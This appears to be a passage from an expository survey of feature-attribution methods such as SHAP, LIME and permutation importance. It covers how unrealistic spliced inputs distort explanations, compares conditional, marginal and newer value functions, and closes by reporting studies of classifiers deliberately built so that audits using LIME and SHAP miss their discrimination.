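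LIME has this problem on tables too, because it samples each column separately and so queries the mixed applicants. Hooker and Mentch think that LIME avoids the problem because it examines the model close to real data, and it would if it made only tiny changes to a real record. A line fitted to all four combinations with equal weights gives income a coefficient of $(1+a-b)/2$, which depends on $a$ and $b$ in the same way. A narrower neighbourhood doesn't help, because the mixed applicants are the nearest neighbours of (1,1). If (0,0), the only other real case, is so far away that it has no weight, income's coefficient becomes $1-b$.

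### An outlier detector with a known answer

Frye and colleagues measured how often splicing produces a wrong explanation, using artificial data for which they knew the right one. They generated 10,000 records, each with 20 features and a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the records, all 20 features were noisy readings of the hidden value, so they were all near 0 or all near 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so they disagreed with the other fifteen.

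A trained isolation forest, a standard outlier detector made of random decision trees, classified every record correctly. Shapley values for the outliers were then computed with the marginal value function, and an explanation counted as wrong unless the first five features received the five largest values. About a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.01), and two-thirds were wrong at 0.15. In one outlier with noise of 0.05, feature 7 ranked above features 2, 4 and 5 even though its value was ordinary. The error rate was far lower with a conditional value function.

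The errors arise because splicing creates outliers, which change the detector's output. Suppose only feature 7 is known, and it is near 1. About half of the borrowed records have the other hidden value, so the spliced record has one feature near 1 and nineteen near 0. The detector gives this record a higher score because it looks like an outlier, and the increase counts as a contribution from feature 7. Frye and colleagues compared the outputs on splices that left out the first five features with the outputs on actual data, and the two distributions were very different.

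The criterion was strict. A single misplaced feature made an explanation wrong, so many of the wrong explanations may still have been mostly right. A random guess would have had a 1 in 15,504 chance of meeting the criterion. The dependence between the features was also extreme, since all twenty were copies of one hidden value, and few real tables have features that dependent, though some come close.

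### Features that seem to reduce accuracy

One such table contains measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from eight features whether an abalone was older or younger than the median age. The network was right 78 per cent of the time. Four of the features are weights and three are lengths, and all seven rise and fall together.

To describe the network as a whole, they averaged each feature's Shapley value for the correct class over the dataset. They interpret this average as the part of the model's accuracy that comes from the feature. With the marginal value function, one measurement had a large negative average, as if the network would predict better without it. With a conditional value function, the averages stayed positive.

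A smaller artificial example shows how a useful feature can get a negative value. Frye and colleagues suggest thinking of its two features as disease severity and treatment intensity, and of the outcome as death. Severely ill patients get intensive treatment more often and die more often, so treatment predicts death in the data as a whole. Among equally ill patients, however, treatment slightly lowers the risk. A decision tree fitted these probabilities exactly.

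Splicing breaks the link between treatment and severity, leaving only treatment's small protective effect. Most patients who died had received intensive treatment, which lowers their predicted risk of death, and most survivors had not, which raises theirs. Both effects lower the score of the correct answer, so treatment's average attribution is negative.

In this example the tree's scores are accurate even for the rare combinations, because the data include some mildly ill patients who received intensive treatment. The negative value correctly reflects that the tree predicts a lower risk when treatment increases and severity stays the same. It is misleading only when read as a share of the tree's accuracy. The abalone result is harder to interpret, because the network's training data may not include any long abalone that weigh almost nothing, so its scores for such animals could be inaccurate.

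### Shuffling one column

Permutation importance shuffles a column instead of filling in missing features, but the shuffled records also combine values from different original records. Hooker and Mentch tested it on data from a known formula with ten features. Five of the features had a coefficient of 1, and the rest had coefficients between 0 and 1.5. They trained random forests and neural networks on 50 datasets of 2,000 records each and averaged the results.

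When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the order of their coefficients. Hooker and Mentch then set the correlation between the first two features, which both had a coefficient of 1, to 0.9. For both kinds of model, these two now ranked above the three other features with a coefficient of 1, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. The ranking for a linear regression didn't change.

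Unrealistic inputs don't distort attributions for linear regression, because it applies the same linear function everywhere, including to feature combinations absent from the training data. Correlation between features distorts attributions only when the model is flexible enough to behave differently away from that data.

To see what a forest predicts where it has no data, Hooker and Mentch generated an outcome that depended only on one feature, $x_1$, plus a little noise. A second feature, $x_2$, had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. On a graph of the two features, the real records lie along the diagonal of a square, and the shuffled records fill the whole square. Near the diagonal, the forest's predictions correctly depended on $x_1$ alone. In the two empty corners, a tree has no records to average, so it reuses an average from one end of the diagonal or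 the other, depending on where it happened to split the data. The forest's predictions in the corners therefore changed with $x_2$, so shuffling $x_2$ produced errors and made an irrelevant feature appear to matter.

Neural networks failed differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, the networks' predictions varied much more in the corners than near the diagonal. In a version of the ten-feature test with up to 5,000 records, adding data removed the error when the correlation was weak but not when it was strong.

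In a real dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features, temperature ranked high in importance when its values were shuffled and the existing forest was reused. It ranked low when a new forest was trained on the shuffled data and the loss in accuracy was measured. Someone choosing features by the first method might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher by the second method.

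The published version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), concludes in its subtitle that measuring importance "requires at least one more model". This can be a retrained classifier or a model that generates realistic replacement values. Borgonovo and colleagues also reject unrestricted shuffling and propose three alternatives that reduce or eliminate the extrapolation.

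Retraining, however, measures how well a new classifier can do without a feature. In the two-feature example, a classifier retrained without income would still be perfect, because savings contain the same information, and so would one retrained without savings. Both features would therefore have an importance of zero, even though every decision depends on them. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing correlated features together to detect such cases. Even then, the result describes how useful the features are for prediction, and the lender's existing classifier might use them quite differently.

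Milder correlations may be enough to make feature rankings inaccurate. Cickovic and Serafino generated tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features, with an outcome that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They trained four kinds of model, explained each with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots (which show the average prediction as one feature changes), and repeated this 500 times. When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the true weights. When the median correlation between features was about 0.2 in magnitude, the median rank agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative.

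Unrealistic inputs may not explain all of that drop. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what each model had learned. When two features are correlated, a model can often use one in place of the other and lose little accuracy. An accurate explanation of such a model would score low in this test. Their results are therefore better evidence against reading attributions as facts about the world than as facts about the model.

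### Grey patches and deleted words

Images and texts have no columns of values to draw replacements from, so most methods cover a patch or remove a word. Training sets contain few photographs with grey squares on them and few sentences with half their words missing. Frye and colleagues instead replaced missing pixels in images of handwritten digits with pixels from other digits. Their network could make intelligent predictions from these spliced images only when almost all of the original pixels remained.

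Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". When they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically shifted the classifier's predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers avoided the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. LIME and SHAP would attribute part of that shift to whichever patches they had removed.

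Sridhar and colleagues measured this bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on complete and on masked inputs. They found it in medical texts and tables as well as images. To reduce it, they adjust the class scores after the model has produced them, which takes little computation. They use a linear formula, with just six parameters when there are two classes, and fit it so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete one. In their tests, this often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model did, and on the brain scans it improved the rankings from LIME and SHAP.

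The success of such a small correction suggests that much of the bias is a general shift towards one class. But the resulting attributions describe the adjusted classifier, which differs slightly from the one making the diagnoses. The fitting also rewards keeping the original diagnosis when the mask covers the tumour, even though the prediction should change in those cases.

The size of the patches matters too. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tested maps of the image regions that matter for a classifier's task by masking an eighth of each image. Masking the most relevant regions reduced accuracy more than masking random ones in all but one combination of model and dataset. With a much finer grid of 56 by 56 cells, masking random cells sometimes reduced accuracy more. The paper suggests that the masked images were too unlike the training data. If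 so, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence of which regions held the relevant information.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) start with the extreme case of a text classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Removing the word leaves only a placeholder, which never appeared in the classifier's training examples. Every explanation would compare the word's score with the placeholder's score, which would depend largely on the classifier's settings and random starting weights.

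They then tested five ways to remove words from longer texts. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, and removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words at random. Each method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. The two best methods were replacing the words with a placeholder and blocking the model's attention to them. Accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zeros in place of the words than with the placeholder. Deleting words outright, as LIME usually does, was up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking attention.

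Most surprisingly, when missing words were replaced with plausible guesses from another language model, the classifier's accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the altered texts are, but it may be a poor measure for this method because a fluent guess can reverse the meaning of a review. The classifier could then judge the altered review correctly and still be marked wrong because its answer doesn't match the original label.

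One proposed remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words as well as complete ones. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points, but it raised accuracy on the altered texts by up to 22.9 points and removed most of the differences between the methods of removing words.

Training on incomplete texts also changed how good the explanations seemed. One common test keeps only the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how much the model's confidence falls. On the sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues found such words just by trying random sets and keeping the best. The ordinary models' confidence was 1.54 points higher on these fragments than on the full text, while confidence fell by 15.38 points for the models trained on incomplete texts. Fragments can make an ordinary model extremely confident, so a few words may look like sufficient evidence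 when the model is mostly reacting to the missing text.

Unrealistic inputs affect any test that judges an explanation by deleting features. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sara Hooker and co-authors (not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch) as showing that an attribution can seem faithful in such a test only because the model performs worse on unfamiliar inputs.

### When the behaviour on odd inputs is worth knowing

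One can argue that a classifier's scores for unrealistic inputs are as much facts about it as its scores for real applicants, because it does return them. Hase and colleagues accept that when an analyst replaces a word and a trained model's confidence falls, the replacement caused the fall, even if a differently trained model would have responded differently. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, and its response to inputs unlike that data partly reflects its settings and random starting weights.

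According to *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), researchers once treated the marginal value function as an easy approximation to the conditional one. Some later argued that it might be better, because it always gives zero credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In the two-feature example, it gives savings no credit when the classifier uses only income. A conditional value function would give savings half the credit, since knowing an applicant's savings reveals her income.

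So the choice depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants to delete the savings column needs to know whether the classifier uses it, regardless of whether savings predicts income. Behaviour on odd inputs also matters if the classifier will receive them. The lender might expand into a country where people with high incomes save little. A faulty data feed might record everyone's savings as zero, or applicants might learn to inflate only one of the two entries. In each case, $a$ or $b$ becomes the score of a real application.

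A refused applicant usually wants to know what about her case led to the refusal, and how the classifier treats people who could not exist is not part of the answer.

Even the engineer has reason to look beyond the attributions, because they depend only on the difference between $a$ and $b$. They are the same for a classifier that approves both kinds of mixed applicant and one that refuses both. If the lender will soon receive such applications, the simplest test is to submit one of each kind and read the scores.

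## Filling in missing features realistically, and what it costs

The obvious remedy for impossible applicants is to borrow missing details only from people who share what is already known. If the applicant is 25, the software takes her length of employment from other 25-year-olds, and nobody in the calculation has spent thirty years in one job. The conditional value function works this way:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

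The conditional value function is the average score of all cases that share the applicant's known features. According to Sarpong and Commey, it matches the marginal value function only when the features are independent.

In the earlier example, income and savings always agree. An applicant for whom both are high has a score of 1, and the average prediction is 1/2. If her income is high, her savings must be high too, and vice versa, so the value of knowing either one alone is 1. Whichever entry comes first adds the whole 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. The calculation no longer uses $a$ and $b$, the scores of the applicants who don't exist, so a classifier that reads only income gets the same explanation as one that reads only savings.

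Weaker dependence has a similar effect to perfect agreement. Suppose half of all incomes and half of all savings are high, the two entries agree for 90 per cent of applicants, and the classifier approves on income alone. Among applicants with high savings, the average score is 0.9. Savings therefore adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.20. Income adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.30. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

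| Entries agree for | Income, marginal | Savings, marginal | Income, conditional | Savings, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The classifier is the same in every row. Only the applicants differ.

### The case for following the data

Frye and colleagues defend this behaviour. They point out that when features determine one another, many formulas give the same score to every real case, as the income-only and savings-only rules do. Whether a formula uses income or savings then depends only on how someone happened to write it, and they want explanations to depend instead on the information in a feature.

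If the other entries in an application are enough to work out the applicant's sex, a lender can hide its use of sex by substituting that calculation wherever the formula uses sex. The new formula has no input for sex, so the marginal attribution for sex is zero, but every decision stays the same.

Frye and colleagues tried something similar with a neural network trained on 1994 census records of about 49,000 Americans. The network used 13 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 and was right 85 per cent of the time. They then trained it further, penalising differences between its scores for the same person recorded as male and as female. The new network was just as accurate and made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data. Its average marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, while its conditional attributions stayed similar to the original's.

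The zero is accurate in that changing the entry for sex alone no longer affects the score, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that men and women now got different results from before. The 98.5 per cent is less striking than it sounds, though, because a network that relied only a little on sex would keep most of its predictions even without that information.

We can't tell what happened from the conditional attribution either. It would be positive if the network had learned to infer sex from other entries, but also if the network used only working hours, for example, and these differed between men and women. Someone investigating discrimination would want to distinguish these cases.

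Frye and colleagues also show that if a classifier's scores equal the true probabilities, the conditional $v(S)$ is the true probability of the outcome given the known features, so the attributions measure how well each feature predicts the outcome. They checked this on the survey, predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of these drugs and computed how much accuracy each drug added on average. The results agreed with the conditional attributions for a single forest trained on all ten.

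That is useful for a researcher who wants to know which drugs predict LSD use but doesn't want to train 1,024 models. But it also means that, for accurate classifiers, the explanation depends mainly on the data, so an auditor who suspects that two accurate classifiers work differently will learn little from it.

### Setting an input and learning its value

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020) make the opposing argument that the value function should measure the effect of fixing the known features, which is different from observing them. If we learn that an applicant has a high income, we also expect her to have high savings, but typing a high income into the lender's software doesn't change the savings entry. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) restates this argument.

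The argument separates the applicant's real income from the number in the income box. Real income may well affect real savings, but the number in one box has no effect on the number in the other. When an analyst sets the income box, the savings box therefore keeps its usual distribution over all applicants. In the notation of causal inference,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

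where $do$ marks a value that somebody sets instead of observing. The right-hand side is the marginal value function. On this view, it is the correct answer to a causal question about the model, and the conditional rule is wrong because it counts correlations between applicants' features as effects of the inputs. (The question is only what the inputs do to the score. What a higher income would do to the applicant's life is a separate causal question.)

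The argument seems right about what an intervention is, but it doesn't make the model's scores for unrealistic inputs any more meaningful. For example, setting a patient's record to both "male" and "pregnant" is a well-defined intervention, yet its effect on the score may depend on the random weights the model started training with.

Yeh and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional rule because it breaks natural axioms. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, which holds for any value function. In the 90 per cent example, savings is not a dummy in the theorem's sense, because learning it raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.9. The rule breaks a similar axiom about the model, under which a feature that the model ignores must get zero. Yeh and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Adler and co-authors considered it an advantage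 in 2018, while Merrick and Taly, like Sundararajan and Najmi, considered it a defect.

The marginal rule can also break symmetry, one of the model-based axioms. Taufiq and colleagues mention that symmetry can fail under both rules when features have different distributions. Suppose a model adds two independent features, and both equal 1 for some applicant. If one feature averages 0 and the other 0.5, their attributions are 1 and 0.5, although the model treats them identically.

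*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the application. The marginal rule suits the engineer who wants to delete the savings column, since her question is about the model. The conditional rule is better for a medical researcher who wants to know which symptoms carry information about a disease, because that is a question about the data.

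It is harder to say whether filling in features realistically suits the refused applicant. She wants the lender to compare her with people who could exist, but she could fairly complain if the explanation attributed the refusal to her savings when the classifier did not use them.

### Estimating the conditional values

The marginal rule needs only a table of records, while the conditional rule needs records that match the applicant on every known feature. The drug survey had ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could draw people with the same answers. If a lender records incomes to the nearest pound, though, the only record that matches the applicant's income may be her own.

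Using the matching records anyway produces a useless explanation. Once any one feature is known, the average score of the matching records is the applicant's own score. The first feature in an order therefore gets the entire difference between the applicant's score and the average prediction. Each feature comes first equally often, so all of them get the same attribution, however the classifier uses them. Yeh and colleagues credit this criticism to Sundararajan and Najmi.

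An analyst therefore has to estimate the conditional values with another model. Some early methods assumed that the data followed a convenient distribution, such as a mixture of bell curves, but these distributions may not be flexible enough for complex data. Frye and colleagues developed two alternatives that use neural networks.

Generative imputation fills in missing features with plausible values. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses each record into a few numbers and another rebuilds the record from them. A third network learns to predict those numbers from the known features alone. To estimate a conditional value, the software samples several sets of numbers from the third network's predictions, builds a complete record from each set, and averages the classifier's scores.

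Direct learning trains a new network to predict the classifier's score from a record with some features hidden. Training hides features at random by replacing them with −1, a value that never occurs in the data. The network's squared error is smallest when it predicts the average score of all cases with the same known features, which is the conditional value.

Frye and colleagues compared the two on four datasets. The figures are mean squared errors in predicting the classifier's full score from some of the features.

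| Data | Marginal rule | Generative imputation | Direct learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

No method can reach zero error, because the hidden features also affect the score. The amount by which a method's error exceeds the lowest possible error is the squared error in its estimates of the conditional values. For drug use, this excess is 0.0005 with direct learning and 0.0100 with generative imputation. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.02 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.10 could easily put two features in the wrong order.

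For the other three datasets nobody knows the best possible figure. The table shows that direct learning is more accurate there, but not how accurate it is. (The high errors in the first column don't count against the marginal rule, which isn't meant to estimate conditional values.)

Direct learning was also more stable when Frye and colleagues repeated the training, and it needed about a tenth as many runs of the classifier. But it requires a new network for each classifier, whereas a lender could train a generative model once and use it to explain every classifier built on the same data.

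Yeh and colleagues find faults in both methods. The invented records don't always keep the applicant's known values, so a record meant to describe a 25-year-old may come out with a different age. They prove that, in direct learning, a network that reaches the lowest possible error on its training records will reproduce the average over exact matches, with its identical attributions. Frye and colleagues chose their network's settings by its error on separate records, which works against this kind of overfitting. Yeh and colleagues concede that strong limits on how closely a network can fit the data may prevent it. They also describe a third approach, which samples possible values and weights them by estimated probability, but each conditional value takes roughly 10 to 100 runs of the classifier.

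The extra work of filling in features realistically can make explanations easier to read. On images of handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues found that conditional attributions traced the pen strokes and picked out a few important blank areas, while marginal attributions were fainter and scattered. This clarity is only weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because conditional attributions will tend to highlight strokes for any classifier that recognizes digits well.

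### Discarding the unrealistic splices

Several researchers have looked for a value function between the two rules, and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes several new ones. Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which makes spliced records in the usual way, throws out the unrealistic ones, and averages the scores of the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr]$$

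Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is the region of inputs that count as realistic. In practice, a separate classifier predicts whether a record belongs to it. ManifoldShap runs the model being explained no more times than the marginal rule does.

ManifoldShap also guarantees that if two models' scores differ by at most $\delta$ within the region, their value functions differ by at most $\delta$, however differently the models behave outside it.

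A small change in the cut-off that defines the region can greatly change how ManifoldShap divides credit. In the 90 per cent example, applicants with high income and low savings make up 5 per cent of the total, and those with low income and high savings make up another 5 per cent. If the region includes every combination held by more than 4 per cent of applicants, ManifoldShap discards nothing and gives income 0.50 and savings 0, as the marginal rule does. If the cut-off is 6 per cent, it discards both mixed groups and gives income and savings 0.25 each, even though the classifier does not use savings.

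Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region protects better against strange behaviour far from the data but makes the attributions less accurate as measures of what each input does to the score. They warn that this loss of accuracy is especially clear when real data occupy a thin part of the input space, which is also when an analyst most needs to avoid unrealistic inputs.

One test of ManifoldShap used a model whose output is its first feature, $x_1$. A second feature, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$ but no effect on the output. The marginal rule always ranked $x_1$ higher. ManifoldShap ranked $x_2$ higher for 4 per cent of 500 test points, and the conditional rule did so for more than 30 per cent.

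The surprisingly high conditional figure follows from the formula. For bell-shaped data like these, with correlation $\rho$, the conditional rule assigns $\rho x_2/2$ to the unused feature and the remainder, $x_1 - \rho x_2/2$, to the only feature the model uses. If $x_1$ is 0.5 and $x_2$ is 1.5, the unused feature gets 0.64 and the used feature gets −0.14.

Taufiq and colleagues then added five times $x_2$ to the model's output outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. The marginal rule now ranked $x_2$ higher for more than half of the test points. ManifoldShap did so for about 10 per cent, the lowest share among the methods they compared.

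They also used real data on criminal defendants and on crime in American communities. They built classifiers that relied only on race for realistic inputs and only on two made-up columns for all others, a way of hiding what a classifier relies on that was known from earlier attacks on SHAP. The made-up columns were correlated with race. Under both the marginal and the conditional rule, a made-up column ranked first more often than race did. With ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most people and a made-up column never did.

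The test favoured ManifoldShap because it used the same region that the classifiers used to decide when to switch rules. An outside auditor would have to guess the region's boundary. Taufiq and colleagues warn that changes to a model's behaviour inside the chosen region can still alter the attributions significantly.

### Weighting inputs by how common they are

Yeh and colleagues keep all the spliced inputs but reduce the influence of rare ones. They replace missing features with the values of a fixed reference input $x'$, called a baseline, and multiply the resulting score by the estimated density $p$ of such inputs in the data:

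$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

In Joint Baseline Shapley (JBshap), the model's prediction for an unrealistic input, such as a pregnant man, hardly counts because the density of such inputs is almost zero. Its value function is provably the only one that satisfies a certain list of axioms, including robustness to changes in the model where data are rare.

JBshap's attributions add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ instead of the difference between two scores, so the total depends on how common the applicant is as well as on her score. Taufiq and colleagues object that JBshap explains the product of the model and the density instead of the model. They give an example with two independent features that follow standard bell curves and a model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2 - x_2^2/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels in the product and gets zero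 attribution, even though it is the only feature the model uses.

A test on 50 photographs fits this objection. Yeh and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how high the score stayed, so lower figures are better. The marginal approach with a fixed baseline did best at 0.504, ahead of JBshap at 0.549 and the conditional rule at 0.556. JBshap led only when they measured the score multiplied by the density. But photographs with missing pixels are unrealistic inputs, which may favor the marginal approach in the first comparison.

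JBshap is faster to set up than direct learning. For 50 classes of photographs, training a classifier to estimate the density took 74 seconds, while training a network to learn the conditional values took 2,976 seconds. Computing the attributions for one image then took about half an hour with either method.

### Can conditional values be manipulated too?

If two models agree on every input that can occur, their exact conditional values are identical. Frye and colleagues present this as a protection against disguised models. Yeh and colleagues reply that real models can seem the same even if they disagree on a few inputs, and that those disagreements can be enough to change a conditional explanation.

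Their evidence also comes from census data. They trained a network to favour one sex, then trained it further to reverse the effect of sex on unrealistic inputs. The predictions stayed the same for over 99 per cent of test cases, but the marginal attribution for sex dropped sharply and in one version turned negative. The two estimates of its conditional attribution fell less, but still by more than half. JBshap's attribution barely changed.

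In the test of direct learning, unlike the others, Yeh and colleagues manipulated the estimating network itself. They retrained it so that sex seemed less important, and its error on separate records went from 0.0278 to 0.0277. An auditor comparing the two networks' errors would therefore have no reason to prefer the original. This is a serious weakness if the lender supplies the estimates, but it doesn't show that exact conditional values are easy to manipulate.

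The other estimate sampled possible values and weighted them by density. Yeh and colleagues kept the calculation stable by setting a minimum output for the classifier that estimated the density. Even very unrealistic inputs therefore had some weight, which may explain part of the fall.

Their theoretical argument depends on defining a robust value function as one that hardly changes even when the model changes a lot where data are rare. But when all the features are known, both the marginal and the conditional value functions equal the applicant's actual score. If she is an unusual applicant, that score may change a lot, and an explanation of it ought to change too, so failing this test isn't always a fault. JBshap passes because it multiplies her score by the data density at her feature values, which is low.

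Taufiq and colleagues use another definition, in which the two models must stay close within a chosen region but can differ without limit outside it. JBshap does not meet this definition, and neither do the marginal and conditional rules. ManifoldShap meets both definitions when its region consists of all inputs above a minimum density.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A lender who trains the same kind of classifier twice on the same data can get different explanations, even with exact attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). A faithful ranking follows the attributions of the model it describes, a stable one is the same for every model the training procedure might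 produce, and a complete one orders every pair of features.

The four-line proof assumes that, for any two collinear features, some trained model gives the first a higher attribution than the second, and another does the reverse. A single ranking has to place one feature above the other, so it must be unfaithful to one of the two models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

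The proof is clearly valid, but it establishes less than the title suggests. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and here the main assumption is already that the models disagree. The theorem gives no reason to doubt a ranking for one particular classifier. If one decision tree uses only income and another uses only savings, their rankings should differ. Caraker and colleagues accept this and say that SHAP computes each model's values correctly.

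Retraining can change the order in which features are ranked. One study reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In its lending example, SHAP ranks income above the debt-to-income ratio in about half of 20 training runs, so the reason a refused borrower receives could depend on a random seed.

The ranking of a collinear pair is a coin flip, as they call it, only when the two features matter about equally. In one of their experiments, with a correlation of 0.7, the order stopped changing once the features' true coefficients differed by 0.2, for example 1.1 and 0.9. Results for stronger correlations are inconsistent. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference in coefficients, the rankings disagreed in 48 per cent of comparisons in one experiment and in none in another.

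Their numerical predictions are also rough. Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, so a feature used early can leave little for a correlated feature to add. At a correlation of 0.9, their basic formula predicts that the model will use the early feature 5.26 times as often as the other. They measured a ratio of 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three splits deep.

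Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional attributions don't avoid the problem when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric roles. Their experiments don't test this directly because, as they acknowledge, the software they used only approximates such attributions. The 90 per cent example partly supports them. Under the conditional rule, income gets 0.30 and savings 0.20 when the classifier reads only income, and the reverse when it reads only savings. The order still changes, but the gap between the two attributions is 0.10 instead of 0.50. A ranking omits the size of the gap, and a reader who saw the numbers would be less likely to treat the top feature as the reason for the decision.

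Their own remedy is to train many models (they recommend at least 25) and average the attributions. Two equally useful features then get roughly equal attributions. In the example where income and savings always agree, averaging the marginal attributions of equal numbers of income-only and savings-only classifiers gives each feature 0.25, the same as the conditional rule. The method requires the training data and the lender's training procedure, so someone with only black-box access can't use it. It also describes what such classifiers do on average, so a borrower refused by an income-only classifier would be told that her savings were equally responsible.

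## Classifiers built to mislead explanation methods

A classifier's scores for unrealistic inputs are usually accidents of training, but a dishonest lender could choose them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, consider a company that wants to use a discriminatory model for bail, parole or credit decisions and must first give regulators black-box access to it. The company can deploy a model with two rules:

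$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the discriminatory rule and $\psi$ is a harmless one that ignores race and gender. Slack and colleagues call this gated classifier a scaffolded classifier. It applies the discriminatory rule to real people and the harmless rule to most of the inputs that LIME and SHAP create.

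### How the harmless rule takes over the explanation

LIME fits its surrogate to thousands of altered inputs and only one real one. If the gate recognises the altered inputs, nearly all of LIME's data come from the harmless rule, which the company never applies to anyone. The surrogate therefore approximates that rule, even though LIME's arithmetic is correct.

SHAP is harder to mislead because its attributions must add up to a real person's score minus the average score. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are men, and each application has ten features. The lender's classifier approves men and refuses women, except on unrealistic inputs, where it approves applications with an even reference number. Its gate recognises every spliced record.

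A man with an even reference number scores 1, while the average score is 0.5. Splices score 1 if they include his number and average 0.5 otherwise, because half the borrowed numbers are even. Adding his reference number therefore raises the average score by 0.5, whatever order the features are added in, and adding any other feature leaves it unchanged. SHAP assigns 0.5 to the reference number and zero to sex.

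A man with an odd number also scores 1, but every splice that includes his number scores 0. The number lowers the score by 0.5 unless it comes last, when it raises the score by 0.5, so its attribution is −0.4. Any other feature that comes last completes the real application and gets credit for the whole rise from 0 to 1. Each of the other nine features comes last in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 0.1. Sex, which alone decided the case, gets the same attribution as each of eight irrelevant features.

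In practice, no gate would work this well. An application with one detail taken from another applicant often looks real, so the gate sends it to the discriminatory rule. The explanation then attributes part of the score to sex again.

### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, known as the COMPAS dataset after the risk-scoring tool whose scores it includes. They also used data on 1,994 American communities (Communities and Crime) and 1,000 loan applicants (German Credit). Their discriminatory rules used only race or only gender. The COMPAS rule, for example, labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. (This was their own rule, not the one in the COMPAS tool.)

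For the first two datasets, the harmless rule used an invented column unrelated to race. For German Credit, it used loan payments as a share of income. They built separate classifiers to mislead LIME and SHAP and tested them on a held-out tenth of each dataset. The table shows how often the top feature shifted from race or gender to the harmless one, and how often the classifiers aimed at SHAP made the same decision as the discriminatory rule.

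| Dataset | Rule used | Shifted in LIME | Shifted in SHAP | Same decision (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to mislead LIME always made the same decision as the discriminatory rule. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its coefficient for the invented column went from 0 to 0.42.

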